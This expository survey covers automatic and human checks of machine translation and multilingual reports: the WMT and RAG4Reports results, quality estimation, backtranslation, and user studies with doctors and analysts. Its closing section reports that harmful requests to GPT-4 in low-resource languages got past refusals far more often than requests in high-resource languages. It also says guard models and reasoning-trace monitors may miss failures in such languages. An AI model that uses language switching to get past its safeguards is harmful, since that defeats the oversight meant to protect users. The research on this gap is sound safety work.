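The 2026 workshop RAG4Reports used the same news collection for two competitions. In one, teams built automatic evaluators and tried to reproduce the human ranking of the 2025 reports. *Crucible @ Rag4Reports*, by Dietz and Yang, reports that no entrant beat the organisers' Auto-ARGUE, which had a correlation of 0.636 with the human ranking. The best entry, which judged citation accuracy, reached 0.559, and a trivial method based on length reached 0.222.

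In the other competition, systems wrote new reports and Auto-ARGUE scored them. Dietz and Yang's best system copied passages word for word from the documents it cited, and its sentence support was 0.965. When the same system condensed each passage into a sentence of its own, support fell to 0.684. Copying prevents mistakes such as dropping the "not" while summarising the Russian story, but an English report would still need a translation of the copied sentence, and the translation could drop the "not".

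A newer model didn't necessarily improve citation support. One team entered two versions of its system whose names refer to GPT-4 and GPT-5. The GPT-4 version had a support score of 0.814 and the GPT-5 version 0.662, with almost identical coverage. The newer model may have put more facts in each sentence, which makes full support harder, but the scores alone aren't enough to confirm this.

Dietz and Yang did not have their system verify its own citations, because that could have inflated their Auto-ARGUE score. They also wrote that reliable evaluation needs human assessors, though their own evaluator was fully automatic. The organisers of RAGTIME planned to keep using human assessors in 2026 but to replace Arabic with Spanish, so the new assessments would cover the languages of the analyst's Russian and Chinese stories but not her Arabic one.

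## Automatic estimates of translation quality

Bilingual assessors like those at RAGTIME are expensive, and the wheat analyst may have nobody to ask before her report is due. If she has a machine translation of the Russian story, a quality estimation (QE) program can rate it against the original within seconds.

*Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) illustrates automatic evaluation with the Italian sentence "Non parliamo italiano" ("We don't speak Italian") and the bad translation "I don't speak Spanish!" A score-based program might give this translation 25%. A span-based program would mark the wrong words, such as "Spanish", and label each error minor or major.

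### How a program learns to rate translations

The programs learn from human ratings. In one method, annotators mark the errors in a translation and then place it on a scale from 0 ("broken") to 100 ("perfect"). In another, called MQM, they mark and classify the errors, and a formula produces the score:

score = −(minor errors) − 5 × (major errors)

COMETKiwi is a score-based program from 2022 that researchers still use for comparison. It works in three steps:

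1. A multilingual language model turns the original and the translation into lists of numbers.
2. A final layer turns those numbers into a single score.
3. During training, researchers adjust the program until its scores come close to the ones people gave.

A later member of the same family, xCOMET, also marks errors and their severity. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (2025) describes Google's 2025 entries, two programs adapted from its Gemma 3 language model, one that scores translations and one that marks error spans.

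Other developers prompt a general-purpose language model to judge translations. *Pterodactyl* (Garland and Berger, 2026) asks GPT-5.4 for a score and doesn't require it to name any errors. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) uses three separate requests to ask GPT-4.1 mini whether the translation is well written, whether it keeps the meaning of the original, and whether names and terms stay the same throughout the document. Each error gets a severity from 1 to 4, and the score is minus the sum of the severities, so a passage with errors of severity 2, 1 and 3 scores −6.

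Only the second request includes the original. The analyst reads English, so she can judge the translation's fluency and consistency herself. She needs a program only to check its meaning against the original.

### Agreement with human ratings

Developers test these programs by comparing their scores with human ratings withheld from the programs. The main public comparison takes place each year at WMT, a conference on machine translation. In 2025 it covered 16 language pairs and tested the scores in two ways. The first test measured how well the scores showed which of two translation systems was better overall, with a result of 0.5 being about chance. The second measured how well they showed which of two translations of the same passage was better, or whether the two were equally good. The table gives average results for the 14 language pairs that had human reference translations.

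| Program | What it reads | Comparing systems | Comparing translations of a passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Original and translation | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| GEMBA V2 (prompts GPT-4.1 mini) | Original and translation | 0.811 | 0.533 |
| MetricX-25-QE | Original and translation | 0.681 | 0.524 |
| COMETKiwi | Original and translation | 0.526 | 0.484 |
| Sentinel-cand | Translation only | 0.572 | 0.494 |
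| Sentinel-src | Original only | 0.509 | 0.193 |
| YiSi-1 | Translation and human reference | 0.791 | 0.558 |

The first test matters to a company choosing a translation system, but the second is closer to the analyst's problem, and its results are much weaker. Sentinel-src never sees the translations, so it rates every pair as equal, and its score of 0.193 is roughly the share of pairs that annotators rated equal. Tossing a coin for every pair would therefore score about 0.40. GEMBA V2 scores 0.533, which is only modestly better.

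The result for Sentinel-cand is more worrying. It is given only the translation, so it cannot detect whether the Russian story contained a "not", but it slightly outscored both COMETKiwi and GPT-4.1 at comparing translations of a passage. The organisers include such programs to show how much agreement with human ratings is possible without the source text. Apparently a good deal is possible, probably because clumsy translations also tend to be inaccurate.

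COMETKiwi may have done badly partly because developers train some translation systems to score well on programs like it. When Lavie and colleagues left out the systems most likely to have had such training, COMETKiwi's result for comparing systems rose from 0.526 to 0.551. The result for COMET-22, a related program that also uses a reference, rose from 0.709 to 0.770. If the company that built the analyst's translation system used a QE program to train it, a high score from that program would be weaker evidence of a good translation.

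In 2026, language models overtook the older programs that compare a translation with a human reference, which had led on individual passages in 2025. Tencent's *Hy-MT3* (2026) reproduces official WMT results for eight language pairs, in which Gemini 3.6 Flash reached 0.924 for comparing systems and 0.736 for individual passages without using a reference. COMETKiwi reached 0.724 and 0.426. The passage measure is a correlation and differs from the one used in 2025, so passage scores from the two years aren't comparable.

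None of the language pairs in either year involved translation into English, which is the direction the analyst needs. *Hy-MT3* reports a small test that includes it. Ten professional annotators scored 651 translations between Chinese and English, and their scores for the same translation had an average standard deviation of about 16 points out of 100. Tencent's own judge, TransRubric, agreed with the experts' final preference in 59.9% of pairs of translations, compared with an average of 54.7% for the annotators. The judge was therefore about as good as one hired annotator, but a difference between 78 and 85 on such a scale means very little.

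### Languages with few resources

The 2026 average combines Czech–German with English–Northern Sámi, so it could hide a weakness in Northern Sámi. The 2025 results by language are more informative, but they don't show a steady decline from large languages to small ones. Measured against a second group of annotators, GPT-4.1 scored 0.863 at comparing systems that translate into Russian, 0.733 for Chinese and 0.695 for Maasai, a language of Kenya and Tanzania.

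On individual Maasai passages, GPT-4.1, GEMBA V2, COMETKiwi and even Sentinel-src all scored 0.673, probably because the annotators rated about two-thirds of the pairs as equal and none of these programs could do better than calling every pair a tie.

A separate test set had about 12,800 human ratings for 11 language pairs involving Sub-Saharan African languages. Lavie and colleagues report that most programs' scores had correlations below 0.4 with those ratings. For Portuguese and Emakhuwa, a language of Mozambique, the correlations were around 0.1, so a score for that pair is almost no help in judging a translation's quality.

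The same score can also reflect different quality in different languages. *XQ-MEval* (2026) compared translations built to have the same quality and found that programs scored some languages higher than others. If the analyst accepts everything above 80, she may be stricter with Arabic than with Russian, or the reverse, and she would need ratings from bilingual people in each language to find out.

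### Marking the errors

An error span could help the analyst more than a score, because the marked words are in English and she can see whether the doubt concerns a comma or a quantity. Some programs also suggest a correction that she can read. In *CompactQE*, Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues get scores, marked errors and corrections in a single step from open models small enough for an organisation to run privately.

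However, programs are still poor at locating the words that contain errors. The 2025 test counted the characters that both the program and the annotators had marked, with half credit when the program got the severity wrong. The table gives F1, which is high only if a program marks most of the errors and little else. Both programs could use a human reference translation where one existed.

| English into | xCOMET-XXL | GemSpanEval | Second human annotator |
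|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 11.5% | 10.6% | 26.4% |
| Chinese | 6.8% | 6.1% | 12.3% |
| Icelandic | 28.7% | 22.3% | 38.2% |
| Egyptian Arabic | 11.5% | 20.6% | 78.0% |
| Maasai | 17.3% | 35.4% | 93.4% |
| Average of all pairs tested | 12.6% | 13.5% | 47.5% |

Maasai looks easy only because annotators often marked whole passages as wrong, so a program could score well by marking a lot of text. For Chinese, two annotators rarely marked the same characters, so part of the programs' low score reflects disagreement about what counts as an error. That explanation is weaker for Russian, where the second annotator scored more than twice as high as either program. On the Russian translations, xCOMET-XXL found about 8% of the text that annotators had marked.

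A translation with no highlighted errors may therefore still contain some, so the lack of highlights is poor evidence that nothing is wrong. In *Should I Share this Translation?* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025), people were shown xCOMET's highlights. If a translation had no highlights, they saw the message "AI did not detect any errors", which is accurate but easy to mistake for approval.

Omissions are also hard to mark, because a missing "not" leaves no wrong word in the translation. Kim and colleagues' program marks an omission on the original text, so the analyst would see a mark on a Russian sentence she can't read. Another 2025 entry puts an empty marker in the translation where something is missing, which would suit her better.

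### A lost "not"

A QE program can agree closely with human ratings and still miss the errors that matter most. Part of the reason is the ratings themselves. Suppose that the Russian story says that Russia will not extend its quota, and two systems translate it:

| Translation | Errors | MQM score |
|---|---|---|
| Russia will extend its wheat export quota past June. | 1 major | −5 |
| Russia will not to prolong it's quota for export of the wheats after of June. | 6 minor | −6 |

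The analyst would much rather have the second translation, but the first gets the better score, even though the annotator noticed the missing word and classified it correctly. A program that learned to reproduce such ratings perfectly would also score the first one higher.

Averages hide the problem further because serious errors are rare. Imagine 1,000 translated sentences. For 990 of them, human ratings average 80 with a standard deviation of 15, and a program reproduces every rating exactly. In each of the other ten, the translation dropped a "not" and reversed the meaning. People rate these 20, but the program gives them 95 because it assesses only the quality of the English. Its correlation with the human ratings over all 1,000 sentences is still 0.89, which a developer would consider very good, even though the program missed every reversed meaning.

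In *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) had three bilingual physicians judge 28 sentences from English hospital discharge instructions that Google Translate had put into Chinese. The researchers deliberately chose difficult sentences. They scored each translation with a COMET program from 2021 and turned the scores into three labels.

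| Label shown | Sentences with moderate to life-threatening risk |
|---|---|
| Meaning is consistent with the original | 2 |
| Most of the meaning remains | 5 |
| Only some of the meaning remains | 2 |

The program gave its worst label to the only life-threatening translation. But two of the nine risky sentences got the best label, and both "high"-risk sentences got the middle one. The labels also depended on small differences in score. On a scale from −1 to 1, scores above 0.101 got the best label and scores below 0.072 got the worst. The team chose these limits with help from a bilingual physician who had rated 125 other sentences, so an overseer without a bilingual colleague could not have set them.

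Nine sentences and a program from 2021 aren't enough to establish how often current programs miss a harmful error. Newer tests do show that a program with a high average score can still be poor at identifying very bad translations. In 2025, GEMBA V2 had the best overall average of the programs that worked without references. Lavie and colleagues also tested how well programs identified translations that annotators had rated below 10 out of 100. For Serbian, GEMBA V2 had an F1 of 29%, compared with 73% for Claude 4 and 86% for a second annotator. Many of these failures were Serbian in the wrong script, which is a different fault from a missing "not". The analyst would notice the wrong script immediately in an English translation.

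She would have more trouble with the translations in CoDrift, a test set that other researchers contributed that year. Each translation starts faithfully and then drifts into fluent text unrelated to the original. COMETKiwi, MetricX and other metrics often gave these translations high scores.

Separate figures for serious errors would help an overseer choose a program. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) measures what share of the severe errors a judge finds, whatever severity it assigns to them. *How Small Can You Go?* tests small models only on whether they can detect meaning-changing errors in English-to-German translations.

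In a new WMT task that comes close to the overseer's own question, programs had to identify passages with no errors, which someone could publish or use without further checks (WMT, 2026). Garland and Berger entered, but could not read Northern Sámi, one of the languages. To test their program, they took 2,000 longer passages, assumed that half were correct, and damaged the rest by adding or deleting random words, changing punctuation and inserting bits of English. They acknowledge that this was a poor substitute for real errors. Random changes usually make a text look damaged, and a program that catches them may still pass a fluent sentence that means the opposite of the original.

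### From a sentence to a conclusion

Suppose the analyst's report concludes from two stories, one about the quota and one about export taxes, that Russian wheat exports will be unrestricted from July. A QE program can score the translation of each sentence in both stories, but it can't score the conclusion, because neither story has a sentence stating it to compare it with. Both translations could be excellent and the conclusion still wrong, perhaps because the second story describes only a proposal.

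Averaging the sentence scores makes a serious error even harder to see. If 40 sentences score 95 and the one with the lost "not" scores 60, the average is 94. The analyst should look at the sentences that her conclusion depends on, so she has to know which ones those are. A score of 95 doesn't mean a 95% chance that a sentence is translated correctly. Even if it did, a conclusion that needed three such sentences would have only about an 86% chance of resting on three correct translations, assuming independent errors.

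She could instead give the program the Russian story and the report's English sentence, as if one were a translation of the other. But a summary leaves things out on purpose, and the program would probably count them as omissions. Judges may also give free translations lower scores. In Kim and colleagues' results, human translators who had corrected a machine's draft came first or second in every language pair they entered, while those who had started from scratch ranked 13.3 on average. One explanation the team offers is that the judge favours translations that stay close to the structure of the original, which a sentence condensing four paragraphs does not.

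Checking whole documents is difficult even when the task is simple. Kim and colleagues' third request, which asks the model to look for names and terms that change within a document, altered about 10% of the scores but changed the error-free label on only 0.7% of passages. They found that the model had trouble keeping track of recurring names over a long text. The model was reading only the translation, whereas checking the analyst's conclusion would require following an argument through several stories in Russian.

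### Translating the translation back

Backtranslation gives its user a text to read instead of a score. If a doctor's English instruction is translated into Spanish and back, and its meaning changes, one of the two translations contains an error, but she can't tell which.

The word *once*, which means "eleven" in Spanish, shows how this can mislead the doctor. If she writes "Take once a day" and the software leaves "once" untranslated, a Spanish-speaking patient may read an instruction to take eleven a day. When the software translates the text back into English, it may leave the word alone again, so the doctor sees exactly what she wrote.

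A second translation can also lead her to reject a correct first one. If she prescribes eleven drops, the correct Spanish is *once gotas*, which a careless translation back into English turns into "once drops".

| Translation into Spanish | Translation back into English | What the doctor sees |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Her own instruction, correctly |
| Wrong | Preserves the error | The error |
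| Right | Adds an error | A false alarm |
| Wrong | Hides the error | Her own instruction, misleadingly |

Mehandru and colleagues note that people routinely use the method, although researchers have long criticised it for these reasons. A better second translator reduces false alarms but may also be better at guessing what a garbled sentence was supposed to say. Ki, Duh and Carpuat justified using Google Translate for the second step by citing high scores from two COMET programs, so one automatic check depended on another.

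The analyst has no English original to compare against, so her closest substitute is to translate the Russian story with a second, unrelated system and compare the two English versions. If one has "will extend" and the other has "will not extend", she knows which sentence to take to a colleague. If they agree, both systems may still have made the same mistake, which is more likely with an idiom or a rare term than with "not".

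One entry at WMT in 2025 automated a similar comparison, using two alternative translations of the same passage to help score each translation. It reached 0.506 on individual passages, compared with COMETKiwi's 0.484. The two programs were also trained differently, so the alternatives may not account for all of this small gain.

### Asking both texts the same questions

AskQE, a method that Dayeon Ki and other researchers published in 2025, breaks the comparison into questions. The version in *Should I Share this Translation?* works as follows:

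1. A language model, Llama 3 70B, lists facts that follow from the English original and writes questions about them.
2. Google Translate turns the Spanish translation back into English.
3. The language model answers each question twice, once from the original and once from the backtranslation.
4. A program compares the two answers and shows matching and differing answers in different colours.

Take the instruction "Take 5 mg each evening. Do not take aspirin." If the translation changes the dose and loses the "not", the doctor might see this table:

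| Question | Answer from the original | Answer from the translation |
|---|---|---|
| What is the dose? | 5 mg | 50 mg |
| When should the patient take it? | Each evening | Each evening |
| May the patient take aspirin? | No | Yes |

The table shows her which facts changed, whereas with a backtranslation she has to find them in a paragraph. But the table only includes facts covered by the model's questions. The examples in the study had an average of 2.65 questions each, and if none of the questions is about aspirin, the table won't reveal the lost "not". The program also mostly compares the wording of the answers, ignoring differences such as capitals and punctuation, so it might treat "half a tablet" and "0.5 tablets" as a disagreement.

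The second set of answers comes from the backtranslation, so errors in the backtranslation carry over to those answers. In the case of *once*, both columns would show "once a day". A model that reads Spanish could answer directly from the translation, but the doctor would then depend on the model's reading of the Spanish.

The analyst would have to reverse the method. A model could write questions about her English report, answer them from both the report and the Russian story, and give her both sets of answers in English. She could read all the questions and answers, and if the two answers to "Will Russia extend the quota?" were "yes" and "no", the disagreement would expose the false sentence. The method would also work on a summary or on a conclusion drawn from two stories, if the questions covered each step.

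This check would work only if the model read the Russian correctly, so she should not use the model that wrote the report. The Arabic story gives no price for Egyptian wheat, so the model must leave that cell empty rather than fill it from memory. No check on the cited pages, including this one, would reveal the cancelled tender.

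## Experiments with people who can read only one side of a translation

Quality scores, error highlights and backtranslations are useful only if people make better decisions after seeing them. Most experiments that test this put participants in the position of the doctor, who can read only the original, and fewer put them in the position of the wheat analyst, who can read only the translation.

### Sharing health advice with a neighbour

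For *Should I Share this Translation?*, Ki and colleagues recruited 73 English speakers in the United States who knew little or no Spanish. They had to imagine passing official COVID-19 guidance on to a Spanish-speaking neighbour. Each participant saw 20 English sentences with Spanish translations and went through the same steps for each one:

1. She marked the translation as safe to share or as needing a bilingual review first, and rated her confidence from 1 to 5.
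2. She saw an aid that was meant to help her judge the translation.
3. She answered both questions again.

Depending on the group, the aid was xCOMET's highlights on the Spanish words, a short written assessment by Llama 3 70B, a backtranslation by Google Translate, or AskQE's table of questions and answers. Five bilingual annotators had judged the translations beforehand, and the team chose ten that were safe to share and ten that were not. Researchers had inserted the errors into human translations. One participant failed both attention checks, which left 18 people for each aid.

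| Aid | Right decisions before | Right decisions after | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question-answer table | 65.9% | 76.5% | 10.6 |
| Backtranslation | 60.3% | 71.6% | 11.3 |
| Model's explanation | 63.4% | 69.3% | 5.9 |
| Error highlights | 59.3% | 64.7% | 5.4 |

Guessing would give 50%. Every aid except the highlights produced a statistically significant gain. People who saw the question-answer table had the best final results, significantly ahead of those who saw explanations or highlights. Their lead over the backtranslation group was not significant. The backtranslation group gained slightly more because it had started lower. With 18 people in each group, the experiment gives little reason to prefer one of these two aids to the other.

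The highlights had an obvious handicap, which some participants pointed out: they marked Spanish words that the participants couldn't read.

### Corrected and spoiled decisions

Ki and colleagues also counted how often people changed their minds. Each group made 360 decisions.

| Aid | Wrong decisions corrected | Good translations newly rejected | Bad translations newly approved |
|---|---|---|---|
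| Question-answer table | 68 | 16 | 12 |
| Backtranslation | 68 | 10 | 16 |
| Model's explanation | 69 | 31 | 17 |
| Error highlights | 52 | 20 | 16 |

The last two columns together make up what the team calls over-reliance, changing a right decision to a wrong one after seeing the aid. The rate was 13.3% for explanations, 10.0% for highlights, 7.78% for tables and 7.22% for backtranslations. People corrected as many mistakes with the explanations as with the tables, but with the explanations they also changed many more right answers to wrong ones.

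In most of those abandoned answers, people had first trusted a good translation and then stopped trusting it. If a doctor made this mistake, a bilingual colleague would spend a few minutes checking a translation that was already good. It is more dangerous to hold back a bad translation at first and then approve it, and people did this about equally often with explanations, highlights and backtranslations.

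Participants recognized good translations better than bad ones. Without an aid, they judged 73.3% of the good ones correctly but did no better than guessing on the bad ones, at 50.9%. With the question-answer table, they judged 84.8% of the good ones and 68.7% of the bad ones correctly, so they still approved almost a third of the bad translations. With explanations, they did nearly as well as with the table on bad translations, at 68.1%, but worse on good ones, at 70.9%.

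Half of the translations in this experiment were bad, and errors are usually rarer than that. Mehandru and colleagues cite a 2019 finding by Khoong and colleagues that 8% of the sentences in Google Translate's Chinese versions of discharge instructions could cause significant harm. Suppose that 8 of 100 sentences are bad and people perform as they did in Ki's experiment. The approximate results would be:

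| | No aid | Question-answer table |
|---|---|---|
| Bad sentences held back | 4 of 8 | 5.5 of 8 |
| Good sentences held back | 25 of 92 | 14 of 92 |
| Sentences for a bilingual colleague to check | 29 | 19.5 |

The table would reduce the colleague's work by about a third and let through 2.5 bad sentences instead of 4. The real benefit could be smaller, since people who rarely see an error may stop looking closely.

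### Giving credit for confidence

A person who makes a mistake but feels unsure may still ask for help, so researchers often measure confidence along with accuracy. Ki and colleagues used confidence-weighted accuracy, which averages a score for each decision. That score is the person's confidence divided by 5, made negative if the decision was wrong, and the average runs from −1 to 1.

Suppose that a doctor makes four decisions. She is right three times, with confidence of 5, 4 and 2, and wrong once, with confidence of 4:

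score = (1.0 + 0.8 + 0.4 − 0.8) ÷ 4 = 0.35

If her confidence in the wrong decision had been only 1, she would have scored 0.50. In the experiment, the final scores were 0.488 with the question-answer table, 0.388 with backtranslation, 0.353 with explanations and 0.239 with highlights.

The score can rise even when decisions don't improve. Someone who is right 60% of the time and always reports a confidence of 3 scores 0.12. If she made the same decisions with complete confidence, she would score 0.20. An aid that only reassured people would therefore look helpful if they were right more than half the time.

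### Doctors and discharge instructions

This matters for the results of the study by Mehandru and colleagues, which used the same score. They asked 65 physicians who knew no Chinese whether they would give a patient Google Translate's Chinese version of each of 28 sentences from discharge instructions. The physicians first judged all the sentences without help. Then 30 judged them again with a quality estimation (QE) label, and 35 with a backtranslation. The team told the physicians to assume that an interpreter had already gone through the instructions with the patient, and to ignore the risk of a lawsuit.

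With the QE labels, confidence-weighted accuracy rose from 11.2 to 19.6, apparently on a scale up to 100. With backtranslation, it rose only from 7.9 to 8.6. The result was the opposite for the dangerous sentences. The table shows how many physicians made the right decision on some of the sentences the team published.

| Instruction, shortened | Risk from the translation | With backtranslation | With QE label |
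|---|---|---|---|
| Resume your epilepsy medicines | Life-threatening | 97% | 80% |
| Take two antibiotics for seven days | High | 94% | 53% |
| The surgeons drained your knee | High | 91% | 37% |
| Drink fluids to stay hydrated | Moderate | 89% | 40% |
| Avoid ibuprofen, naproxen and aspirin | Mild | 31% | 23% |

The QE program had wrongly labeled both high-risk translations as keeping most of their meaning, which partly explains why physicians gave them to a patient. These figures are therefore better evidence about one program from 2021 than about QE in general. Backtranslation can fail too, as in the last row, where most physicians in both groups made the wrong decision about the painkillers.

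The physicians with QE labels did better on good translations, and those with backtranslations did better on bad ones. Errors in the backtranslations may have made physicians more suspicious in general, so that they held back more good translations as well as bad ones. That caution would be reasonable for prescriptions, but for appointment reminders it would hold back too many good translations. Ki's participants did not show the same pattern. Their backtranslation group correctly judged 80.5% of the good translations, perhaps because a human translator's Spanish is easier for software to translate back into English.

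Physicians preferred QE labels to backtranslations, even though the labels did worse on the dangerous sentences. When asked how confident they would be using their aid in clinical work, those with QE labels gave an average of 2.6 out of 5, and those with backtranslations gave 1.6. A hospital that chose a tool based on its doctors' preferences might well choose the wrong one.

### More confidence, no better translation

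A person who suspects a bad translation can also reword the original and translate it again. In *Backtranslation Feedback Improves User Confidence in MT, Not Quality*, Zouhar, Novák and colleagues (2021) studied people who wrote in English for translation into Czech or Estonian, languages they did not know. Seeing a backtranslation made them more confident in the translations but did not improve translation quality.

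This result is compatible with the gains Ki and colleagues measured, since it is easier to notice that a sentence has come back wrong than to work out which English wording will translate correctly. But the extra confidence is a problem, because people who feel surer of a translation are less likely to ask a Czech speaker to check it.

All three experiments used older systems. The programs behind the aids date from 2024 or earlier, and Ki's translations contained planted errors instead of a current model's own mistakes. A newer model would probably write a better explanation or question table, but it would also produce fewer of the clumsy sentences that make people suspicious. These results therefore don't show how well an overseer would do today.

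### Two English texts side by side

Backtranslation depends on people noticing differences between two texts in their own language. Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested how well people's quality ratings reflect such differences in *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge*. They showed 306 people a system called TransLingo, which appeared to translate an English text into Chinese and then back into English. The team had prepared two versions of the final English in advance. One was a ChatGPT-4 paraphrase that prioritized readability, and in the other a researcher had restored much of what the paraphrase had lost.

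Some participants read two simple children's stories, and those who saw the fuller version gave higher ratings than those who saw the easy one. Others read two passages from an old translation of Marcus Aurelius's *Meditations*, with sentences averaging 72 words. The easy version of these passages overlapped far less with the original's main vocabulary than the fuller version did (0.14 compared with 0.45, on a scale from 0 to 1). Yet the ratings of the two versions did not differ reliably, even though participants had the original in front of them.

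Some of the raters may have noticed the losses and preferred the clearer text anyway, because the question asked about the overall quality of the translation. Mao and colleagues also collected ratings of the two versions at different times and did not randomly assign people to a version. Stoic philosophy is also an unusual test. Translations of a news story about a wheat quota are much easier to compare. But the decree behind that story has long sentences and exceptions, and if the analyst read two English translations of it, she might miss a condition that one of them had dropped.

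### The missing original

Participants in all of these experiments could read the original, as the doctor can and the analyst can't. Ki and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test people who can read only the translation. For such people, they write, highlights could stay where they are, explanations would have to be in the reader's language, the question table would need rebuilding, and backtranslation would no longer be suitable. The analyst therefore can't rely on their ranking to choose an aid, because backtranslation was one of the two best aids in their experiment, and highlights, the worst, might work better for readers who can understand the highlighted words.

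In *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested people in a position similar to the overseer's. At a language museum in Washington, 452 visitors read short Spanish messages with English translations. After each message, they chose which of two photographs showed the place the writer was describing. In one message, the writer said she had stepped on letters and signs from many languages, but the translation read "Write letters and signs of many languages". The correct photograph showed a floor covered in lettering, and the other showed notes stuck to a wall.

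Each visitor made four choices, two of them with faulty translations. People who knew Spanish well chose about as accurately with misleading translations as with correct ones. Those with little or no Spanish made more mistakes when the translation was misleading, but their confidence did not significantly fall. Knowing some Spanish helped people notice clumsy English but not a wrong meaning, so a year of evening classes may not be enough for an analyst who needs to catch misleading translations.

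The 63 visitors who knew no Spanish showed no sign of noticing even the clumsy translations, such as one that mentioned "a bristle instrument in a showcase". English speakers had noticed these faults when the team tried out the materials. The result is surprising, but the evidence is weak because there were only about 21 such visitors for each type of error, and each saw two faulty translations.

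Xiao and colleagues concluded that people relied on bad translations because they couldn't check them, not because they believed them. Visitors who had lost points through a misleading translation more often reported comparing the Spanish with the English, but the comparison didn't help those who couldn't read Spanish well. But the visitors had to pick a photograph, and following a doubtful translation is sensible when the alternative is a guess. The analyst, by contrast, can leave a sentence out of her report or send it to a colleague. Giving visitors similar options would have tested whether people know when they need help.

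### Learning that a translation was wrong

The visitors found out after every choice whether they had been right, but the analyst may never find out. People who learn of an error don't always become more careful. In *Fluency Over Adequacy*, Martindale and Carpuat (2018) had 89 people in the United States read five machine-translated news passages. The participants rated their trust in each translation before and after seeing a human translation of the same passage. The fourth machine translation was clumsy for one group and fluent but misleading for another.

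Readers reacted strongly to the clumsy passage and were much less concerned about the misleading one, although they had seen what it should have said. Martindale and Carpuat had expected the misleading passage to damage trust more. Readers had some reason to dislike the clumsy passage, since half of the otherwise attentive ones couldn't answer a simple question about it. Each group saw only one faulty passage, so the result could depend on which passages the researchers chose.

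In the museum, people's willingness to use the translator again averaged 2.81 out of 5 after clumsy translations, 2.90 after misleading translations that affected the choice of photograph, and 3.00 after wrong translations that did not. These differences are small, but they suggest that people take an error in meaning more seriously when it has bad consequences for them. An error in the wheat report might have no bad consequences for the analyst until somebody had traded on it.

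### Intelligence analysts and a second translation

Intelligence agencies collect more foreign-language text than their linguists can read, so analysts who don't know the language use machine translation to decide which documents a linguist should see. Martindale and Carpuat (2025), in *Improving MT-enabled Triage Performance with Multiple MT Outputs*, tested 26 such analysts at a US agency. The analysts read translations of Persian comments on news sites and marked those that expressed opinions about the war in Ukraine or about Hezbollah and ISIS. For each comment they marked, they also recorded whom it was about and whether it was positive or negative.

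With a single translation, the analysts identified the subject correctly nearly 80% of the time and the attitude 70.5% of the time. Bad translations lowered accuracy on attitude only from 72.5% to 67.7%, perhaps because the rest of the conversation contained clues.

Adding a translation from a second, different system made the analysts better at judging relevance. The odds of a right answer rose by a factor of 2.26, so an analyst who had been right 75% of the time would be right about 87% of the time. Adding a translation from an older, rule-based system helped less, and would raise that analyst to about 82%. Adding both translations would give about 84%, less than adding the second modern one alone.

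The wheat analyst's best substitute for backtranslation is to compare two independent translations of the Russian story, and this experiment comes closest to testing that. The result is encouraging, but the experiment probably exaggerates the benefit, because the researchers made sure that every task included at least two comments that the first system had translated badly and the second adequately. Both modern systems also predate the use of large language models for translation, and two current models might have more mistakes in common.

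The extra translations did not significantly improve judgments of attitude, so an analyst could get better at finding comments about Hezbollah without getting better at telling whether the writer supported it. For the wheat report, that would mean finding the right story about the quota but still not knowing what it said, although a plain "will not extend" is easier to translate than a sarcastic comment. Martindale and Carpuat advise agencies to keep their existing rule that nobody should report from a machine translation until someone who knows the language has verified it.

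The analysts' answers were considerably more accurate when they reported higher confidence, whether or not they saw extra translations.

### Medical reviewers and translated trials

Researchers who combine the results of medical trials have a task even closer to the analyst's, because they must copy exact facts out of foreign documents. In *Data extraction from machine-translated versus original language randomized trial reports*, Balk, Chung and colleagues (2013) took ten trials each in Chinese, French, German, Japanese and Spanish. Two fluent readers extracted data from each original and reconciled their answers to make an answer key. Two researchers who did not speak the language then extracted the same data from a Google Translate version.

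Spanish gave the best results. Extractors were right more than half the time on 93% of the items, compared with 78% for Chinese. They extracted a trial's design and treatment more accurately than its outcomes, and they had particular trouble with numerical results such as the difference between two groups. Someone who needs prices and tonnages from a translated source may have similar trouble.

Extractors' confidence in a translation barely predicted their accuracy. Across all five languages, they were right 76% to 79% of the time at every level of confidence. With Chinese articles, they were right 88% of the time when they had little confidence and 73% when they had more. French was the exception, as extractors were right 94% of the time when their confidence was high and 67% otherwise.

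The intelligence analysts may have judged their own performance more accurately because they had experience with translated text and were reading short comments. Balk's extractors were working on randomly chosen medical topics that they may not have known well. Extractors also make mistakes with trials published in English, so translation did not cause every error. Google Translate has improved greatly since 2013, so its error rates should now be much lower. People may not have become better at recognizing the remaining errors, since fluent English gives them fewer reasons to doubt a translation.

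Few published reviews report using machine translation. *Artificial Intelligence and Automation in Evidence Synthesis* examined 2,271 reviews and found that 584 had translated studies from other languages. Human translators worked on 482 reviews, and 93 reported using electronic tools. For about 64% of the reviews, it was unclear whether anyone had translated anything.

*Physical rehabilitation approaches for the recovery of function and mobility following stroke*, a Cochrane review, describes one way to limit the risk. The team used Google Translate to extract data from some of its Chinese trials, and a Chinese-speaking member checked a random 10% of that data and found no serious errors. This result is more reassuring if the sample was large. If it contained only 30 items and all were right, the true error rate could still be close to 10%. For the rest of the data, the team asked a Chinese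 speaker only when the English seemed uncertain. A random check can also find errors in sentences that seem clear, such as one where the translation omits a "not".

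## Tests of refusals, filters and reasoning traces outside English

Automatic safeguards matter more when nobody who reads the language checks an answer. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and many add a guard model, a separate classifier that screens the main model's inputs or outputs for harmful content. Some monitor the reasoning trace, the text a model writes while working towards its answer. If these safeguards fail most often in languages such as Yoruba or Khmer, human reviewers may not catch the failures, because bilingual reviewers for those languages are hard to find.

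### Refusals by language

The best-known result is from 2023, when Yong, Menghini and Bach tested GPT-4 with harmful requests in different languages. Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, a review of 50 studies, give the figures: 79% of the attempts succeeded in low-resource languages, and under 15% in high-resource ones. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so these rates are history, but the later studies in the review still find a gap. (The review covers only studies published in English, which is awkward for this subject.)

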